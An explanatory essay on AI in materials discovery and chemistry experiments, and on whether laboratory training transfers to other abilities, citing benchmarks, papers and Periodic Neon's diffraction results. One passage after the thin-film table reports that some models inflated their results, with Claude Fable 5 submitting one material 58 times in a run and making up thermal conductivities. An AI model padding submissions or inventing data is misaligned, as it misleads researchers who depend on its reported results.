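Dynamic stability is a weaker condition than being on the convex hull. Diamond is dynamically stable even though graphite has lower energy, so a candidate material can meet this condition and still be very hard to make.

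The seven models proposed more than 500 previously unknown materials between them. They also had to write recipes for depositing their materials as thin films. Thin-film specialists, from doctoral researchers to professors, wrote the marking criteria. A language model then graded the recipes, and the specialists checked and adjusted its grading.

| Model | Successful candidates per run | Recipes with critical flaws | Plausible recipes |
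|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | 0 |

"Plausible" means only that a reviewer would try the recipe. Most of the other recipes had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal, and some would have been dangerous to attempt. Some models also inflated their results. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times in a single run and made up thermal conductivities in another.

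In August, Discovered Materials was trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, but it doesn't appear to have announced a result. Its published table doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The company has a commercial interest in the problem. It plans to patent useful materials and license them to chip manufacturers, according to HostZealot's *The AI Material Hunt That Begins Inside the Fab*. A test in which general models find candidates but can't make them also suggests a need for companies with laboratories. But the company has published the candidates, so other chemists can check whether the task is as hard as it looks.

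### Experiments that AI planned

Language models do much better with familiar materials. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) asked a chemist and a language model for recipes for the same layered oxides, some known and others plausible but unreported. They then followed each recipe twice in the laboratory.

In the first round, human recipes produced the known compounds 83% of the time and the model's recipes 75% of the time. For the unreported compounds, where signs of any new substance counted as success, human recipes succeeded 17% of the time and the model's 22%. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

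When the chemist and the model had both failed to make a compound, they saw the results and tried again. For La₄Ni₃O₁₀, both had first chosen too low a temperature and oxygen pressure, and both succeeded the second time. For unreported compounds, the second-round success rates were 22% for the human recipes and 14% for the model's. Bassen and colleagues say the humans did better, but the eight-percentage-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about nine points.

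The only new compound whose structure was determined, Ba₃PtO₅, was made by accident. A recipe written by a human called for heating barium carbonate with terbium oxide in a platinum crucible, but the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead and formed the crystals.

The most impressive case of AI directing experiments comes from medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory run by Molecule.one. The goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction. GPT-5.4 chose a version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. This version works badly for a group of molecules common in drugs, and GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

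The laboratory ran 10,080 small reactions in two rounds, with the second based on an analysis of the first. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists repeated 14 reactions by hand at a larger scale and got higher yields in 11. Four outside chemists reviewed the work, and OpenAI says their assessments supported its view that the result was new.

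People still wrote the prompts used to guide and grade the model's ideas, chose four of the highest-ranked proposals, prepared materials and corrected the experimental plans. The largest correction removed a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. Laboratory tests supported two of the other three proposals and refuted the third.

This is OpenAI's account of its own model, and no independent laboratory had repeated the result when the company published it. Still, GPT-5.4 chose a worthwhile problem, proposed an idea that surprised chemists and used one set of results to plan the next experiments.

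Narrower systems need less help because people have already chosen the question. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for the best recipe for each of six colours. In AutoLabs, language-model agents write the instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World reports that for four of five test experiments, the agents produced instructions the equipment could load every time, but that the robot could fully carry out only two of the experiments.

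Striking results in this field need checking, even when from a respected institution. In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after starting to use AI. The study drew wide attention, but in May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Which failures count against general intelligence

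A laboratory project can fail because the AI reasoned badly, the necessary data don't exist, chemists never wrote down what they know, or the equipment can't do what the plan requires. One way to tell these causes apart is to supply what seems to be missing and see whether the AI then succeeds.

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a solar-cell material that a laboratory could make but nobody had tried in a cell. Using only web search, the model proposed a sulphide already discussed in the literature and adapted a recipe from a related compound.

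Given a large database of calculated crystals, the model found a less obvious candidate but still had to rely on an old paper for the synthesis. The researchers then added a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions, along with their group's written procedures and rules of thumb. The model rejected its first choice because the best reaction for making it would release only 6 meV per atom. It chose Sr₂ZnP₂ instead, and specified the starting materials, a crucible that wouldn't react with them, a heating schedule and the impurities to look for in the X-ray pattern.

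The model's reasoning ability was the same each time, so most of the difference came from what it had access to. But the researchers added the reaction table and the written know-how together, so their comparison can't show which mattered more. They also ran each version only once and made none of the materials.

Most of the other failures are fairly easy to sort.

| Failure | What was probably missing | Evidence against general intelligence? |
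|---|---|---|
| Eleven A-Lab targets reacted too slowly | Equipment and procedures for regrinding and reheating | No |
| Three A-Lab targets had the wrong calculated stability | Accurate data | No |
| An ingredient evaporated before it could react in the A-Lab | Data on which powders react early enough | No |
| Tammann's rule failed for most pairs | Data | No |
| AutoLabs' robot could fully carry out two of five experiments | Equipment | No |
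| The model's recipe for LaNiO₃ failed, while a chemist's recent technique worked | Specialised know-how | Only if the model couldn't learn the technique |
| GPT-5.4 planned to use an unsuitable solvent | Reasoning, since the risk was one that chemists could foresee | Slightly |
| Models misread simulated X-ray patterns | Reasoning or accurate vision | Yes, if they also fail with ordinary software |
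| Models wrote hopeless recipes for thin films | Know-how, data and reasoning | Partly |

The A-Lab's failures with slow reactions were clearly due to missing equipment and procedures. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Any solid-state chemist would know to try this, but the A-Lab's software didn't have it as an option. The A-Lab is also a collection of narrow programs, so its mistakes are little evidence about general models.

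An AI's lack of practical know-how is harder to judge. If an AGI only has to be able to learn laboratory work, knowing few laboratory techniques isn't strong evidence against general intelligence, but failing to learn them from instruction and experience would be. The La₄Ni₃O₁₀ result and GPT-5.4's second round of experiments show some ability to use feedback, though neither is comparable to months of laboratory training.

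The thin-film recipes are the most serious evidence of weak reasoning. Experts could see from the written plans that most would fail, without needing details that only an experiment could reveal. The share of recipes with critical flaws also ranged from 81% to 100% across models, although all the models could be trained on much the same published chemistry. A model that could assess the limits of its own knowledge would have flagged the cases where it had no workable route.

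But Discovered Materials didn't report how well human chemists did on the same task. Some of the 500 materials may be impossible to deposit as films by any known method, in which case an expert's recipes would fail too. A few thin-film specialists could write recipes for a random sample of the candidates, and other specialists could grade them without knowing who wrote them. This would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

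## Whether training on scientific work makes a model more capable elsewhere

Training on laboratory results would probably help with failures like the hopeless thin-film recipes, but that alone wouldn't make it necessary for AGI, because a developer could build a general model first and teach it chemistry afterwards. Laboratory training would be necessary only if it improved abilities that a model uses outside the laboratory and no other training could produce the same improvement.

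Transfer is improvement on tasks a model was not trained on. A model that practises reading the X-ray patterns of copper compounds might get better at reading those of iron compounds, which is near transfer, or at working out why a delivery company keeps missing its deadlines, which is far transfer. The argument that AGI needs laboratories depends on far transfer.

### A fair test

In a fair test, developers would train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing power, one on the results of real experiments and the other on different tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They would then test both copies on tasks unrelated to either kind of training.

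Suppose the original model scores 40% on the unrelated tasks, the copy trained on laboratory work 46%, and the other copy 49%. Laboratory training transferred, adding six points, but the other training added nine. Without the second copy, one might conclude that laboratory training was especially useful for unrelated tasks.

If the scores were reversed, laboratory training would have been the better use of that much computing power. It still wouldn't be necessary if the second copy could catch up with more training, or with a different kind, such as running a simulated business. The best evidence that AGI needs laboratories would be a difference in scores that remained whatever else developers tried.

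Nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from models trained on mathematics, where answers are cheap to check.

### Transfer from mathematics

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research suggesting that people who learn to solve mathematical problems get better at reasoning in general. Language models trained on such problems might too, or they might only get better at mathematics tests.

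Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

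The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another attempted the problems itself and was scored on whether its final answers were correct.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
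| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on all twelve tests, including six that aren't listed here. Imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

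The amount of transfer is easy to overstate. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the other reasoning tests, this gives about 80% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but most of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without ACPBench, the figure is about 15%. Some of the apparent transfer may be learning to give answers in a usable form, since the original model had no training in how to answer questions and both training methods raised its ACPBench score above 65%.

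Reinforcement learning mainly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task. On mathematics problems, the internal activity of the copy trained by reinforcement learning differed from the original's less than half as much as that of the copy trained by imitation. One explanation is that the model learned to reason for longer and correct itself without losing much of what it already knew. If so, many kinds of checkable tasks could probably teach the same habits, and experiments would be an expensive way to teach them.

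*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found less transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on unfamiliar mathematics tests but brought only limited gains in programming and science. The largest models tested, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Both used models that are small by current standards, so neither shows what would happen with the best models of 2026.

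### Models trained on chemistry

If far transfer is uneven even for mathematics, one would want direct evidence before expecting it from chemistry. So far there is very little.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model. Its developers alternated between reinforcement learning, in which programs checked the model's answers, and training it to imitate successful answers. The tasks included designing and modifying molecules and planning how to make them. The model can solve chemistry problems that models without this kind of reasoning often can't.

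ether0 learned mainly from organic molecules written in a text notation called SMILES, in which aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. The notation records which atoms are bonded to which, but it isn't designed for a crystal's repeating pattern. Its developers therefore don't expect ether0 to do well at inorganic tasks such as generating crystal structures.

Practice with organic molecules is predicted not to help a model much with crystals, though a model trained on a wider range of chemistry might do better. If that prediction is right, practice with organic molecules also seems unlikely to help much with law or logistics.

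In *PLaID++*, Xu, Desai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to generate crystals. Its crystals were stable, distinct and new about 50% more often than those from earlier methods. A model trained this way can keep generating the same few crystals, so the researchers made its choices more random.

Producing varied designs is a better candidate for a skill that mathematics training doesn't supply. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, whereas an engineer or an architect often wants many different designs that all meet the requirements. A model that learned to produce varied crystals might also produce more varied bridge designs. The *PLaID++* benchmark result is for crystal generation, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Developers could also teach the skill directly on bridge designs, using engineering software to check them.

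### What Periodic Neon learned from a laboratory

Periodic Labs announced its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. Unlike ether0, Neon learned partly from new experiments in the company's own laboratory. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on scientific papers, code and its own experimental data. The company then used reinforcement learning on its laboratory results.

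Neon's task is to identify what an experiment produced. A sample often contains leftover ingredients and by-products as well as the intended material, and their X-ray peaks overlap. Experts sometimes need hours to interpret a complicated X-ray pattern. Neon can use diffraction software and materials databases, and it is given information about how the sample was made.

Periodic's test, FrontierXRD, has 134 real samples. The complex ones with an accepted answer contain about five crystalline substances on average. Neon succeeded 55.3% of the time, equivalent to about 74 samples, while Kimi K2.6 without the extra training succeeded 2.7% of the time, or on three to four samples. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded about 40% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon. Neon cost a little over $4 per sample, while each of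 those two models cost more than $7.

With 134 samples, chance could easily move a score by eight percentage points in either direction. Neon's lead over Fable is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

All the models used Periodic's software tools, which 网易 reports gave 3.8 times the success rate of a set-up combining Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with standard diffraction tools, at about the same cost. The general models in the Alibaba test by Xu and colleagues had to interpret simulated patterns without such tools. Fable's result suggests that good software doesn't remove the difficulty, at least for messy samples.

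The jump from 2.7% to 55.3% doesn't show how much the experiments contributed, because Periodic also added papers and code and gave the model practice with the tools. Comparing the model with a copy of Kimi K2.6 that got the same training without the laboratory data would help separate these effects.

Periodic did check for near transfer by removing some chemical systems from the training data and testing Neon on 198 samples from those systems. Neon again beat the general models, so some of what it learned about interpreting patterns applies to unfamiliar compounds. The company acknowledges that this set is easier than FrontierXRD.

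Neither 网易 nor DeepTech深科技 reports a score for Neon on anything except diffraction. Neon might be better than Kimi K2.6 at programming or planning a long project, or it might have become worse, as Huan and colleagues' model trained by imitation became worse at following instructions. Periodic is now working on having the model plan experiments, design syntheses and decide what to try next. If it trains Neon on those tasks, only improvement at other tasks, such as planning something outside the laboratory, would count as transfer.

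### Transfer from general models to science

There is more evidence that general training helps with science. Huan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its score rose by 15 points on GPQA Diamond, which is nearly half chemistry. On FrontierXRD, Fable closed about 70% of the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Neon, presumably without having been trained on any of Periodic's laboratory data.

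General models can also help with real syntheses. Linford (2026) reports in *Google's AI runs real lab experiments that hold up* that Google's Co-Scientist, which is built on the company's general-purpose models, designed a non-hazardous way to make an MXene. MXenes are extremely thin sheets of metal carbide or nitride, and chemists usually make them with dangerous hydrofluoric acid. Co-Scientist also wrote recipes that produced semiconductors one layer thick at the first attempt. Human experts worked with it in the laboratory.

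OpenAI advertises Astra's strength in both science and other work. That strength fits the cognitive view of AGI but doesn't prove it. Companies rarely disclose exactly what their models trained on, and "general" training can include a lot of chemistry, so Astra is a poor substitute for the second copy in a fair test.

General training also leaves gaps. The models that Discovered Materials tested could find promising insulators by calculation but wrote only one plausible recipe. Neon's lead suggests that laboratory data can fill some gaps of this kind. Few people dispute that such data helps make a model good at chemistry.

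### Why AlphaFold tells us little about transfer

AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements and remained specialized. According to 机器之心, Fedus cited it as an example when he told Foody that machine learning isn't magic, and that a system gets good at whatever its data and tasks teach it. If so, one might expect laboratory training to make models excellent at laboratory science but no more capable elsewhere.

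AlphaFold is weak evidence for that conclusion. It can't attempt unrelated tasks, such as fixing a program or planning a holiday, so it had no way to show far transfer. It also started with no general abilities that the protein data could have strengthened. GNoME has the same limitations.

A more informative experiment would turn the protein structures into problems for a language model and then test the model on unrelated work.

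Specialised systems can still contribute to AGI through what their developers learn. Periodic found that reinforcement learning worked better when the model had first learned scientific knowledge, according to 网易. The company also built a training system for problems where a single attempt can take more than an hour. Other companies could use both lessons without running any experiments. But developers of coding agents also need to train models on long tasks, so they would have reason to learn how to do this anyway.

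### How much laboratory data would be enough

Supporters of laboratory training can reply that nobody has had the data to test the idea properly. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Periodic Labs and Radical AI, a start-up that develops alloys, think the scientific literature contains too little high-quality experimental data to train large models for physics and chemistry. They hope that results from their own laboratories will give models "a form of scientific intuition". ether0's expected weakness with crystals is little evidence of what training on a much broader set of experiments could do.

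This is a fair reply to the evidence so far. But supporters should be able to say how much data would be enough, since otherwise no negative result could count against their claim.

Huan and colleagues drew their mathematics problems from two collections totaling around 50,000, and reinforcement learning on those problems raised the programming score by 11 points. With that as a rough guide, the contrast would be meaningful if 50,000 varied laboratory problems produced no far transfer in a similar model.

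The cost depends on whether the model can reuse old results. A model can try many times to identify what a finished sample contains without new experiments, because the laboratory has already recorded the answer. If it has to invent recipes, each new recipe needs another experiment. The table is based on the earlier illustrative price of $300 per experiment and an assumed eight new recipes per problem.

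| | Interpreting recorded results | Inventing recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Experiments | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost of experiments | $15 million | $120 million |
| Time at the A-Lab's maximum rate | 250 days | About 5½ years |

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round, so it could afford the first version. Public datasets are much smaller. The A-Lab's study of pairs of powders produced 1,000 usable results, and the experiments GPT-5.4 planned covered 10,080 reactions of one type. It would not be surprising if training on either produced no far transfer.

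The variety of experiments matters as well as the number. If all 50,000 samples were possible superconductors, a negative result might only show that superconductors are a narrow subject. The data should also cover alloys, organic reactions, batteries and perhaps living cells, and should include failed experiments. The model must also get much better at the laboratory problems, since it can't transfer what it hasn't learned. Neon shows that such improvement is possible for at least one task.

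The unrelated tests would also have to be large enough to detect a small advantage. If each copy attempts 1,000 tasks and gets about half right, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.4 percentage points. Finding no difference would then rule out an advantage as large as the 11 points in programming, but would not rule out one of three points. With 10,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Researchers should also train several copies of each kind, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

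If the laboratory copies still had no advantage, far transfer might appear only with much more data, as supporters could argue. But if transfer required as many experiments as AlphaProof had proofs, developers would have a strong reason to look for another way to build AGI.

Periodic could get some evidence sooner by giving Neon and Kimi K2.6 the same tests of programming, planning and following instructions, which would require no new experiments. If Neon did better, the company could train another copy of Kimi K2.6 on software tasks, using as much computing power as Neon's extra training, and see whether Neon still did better than that copy.
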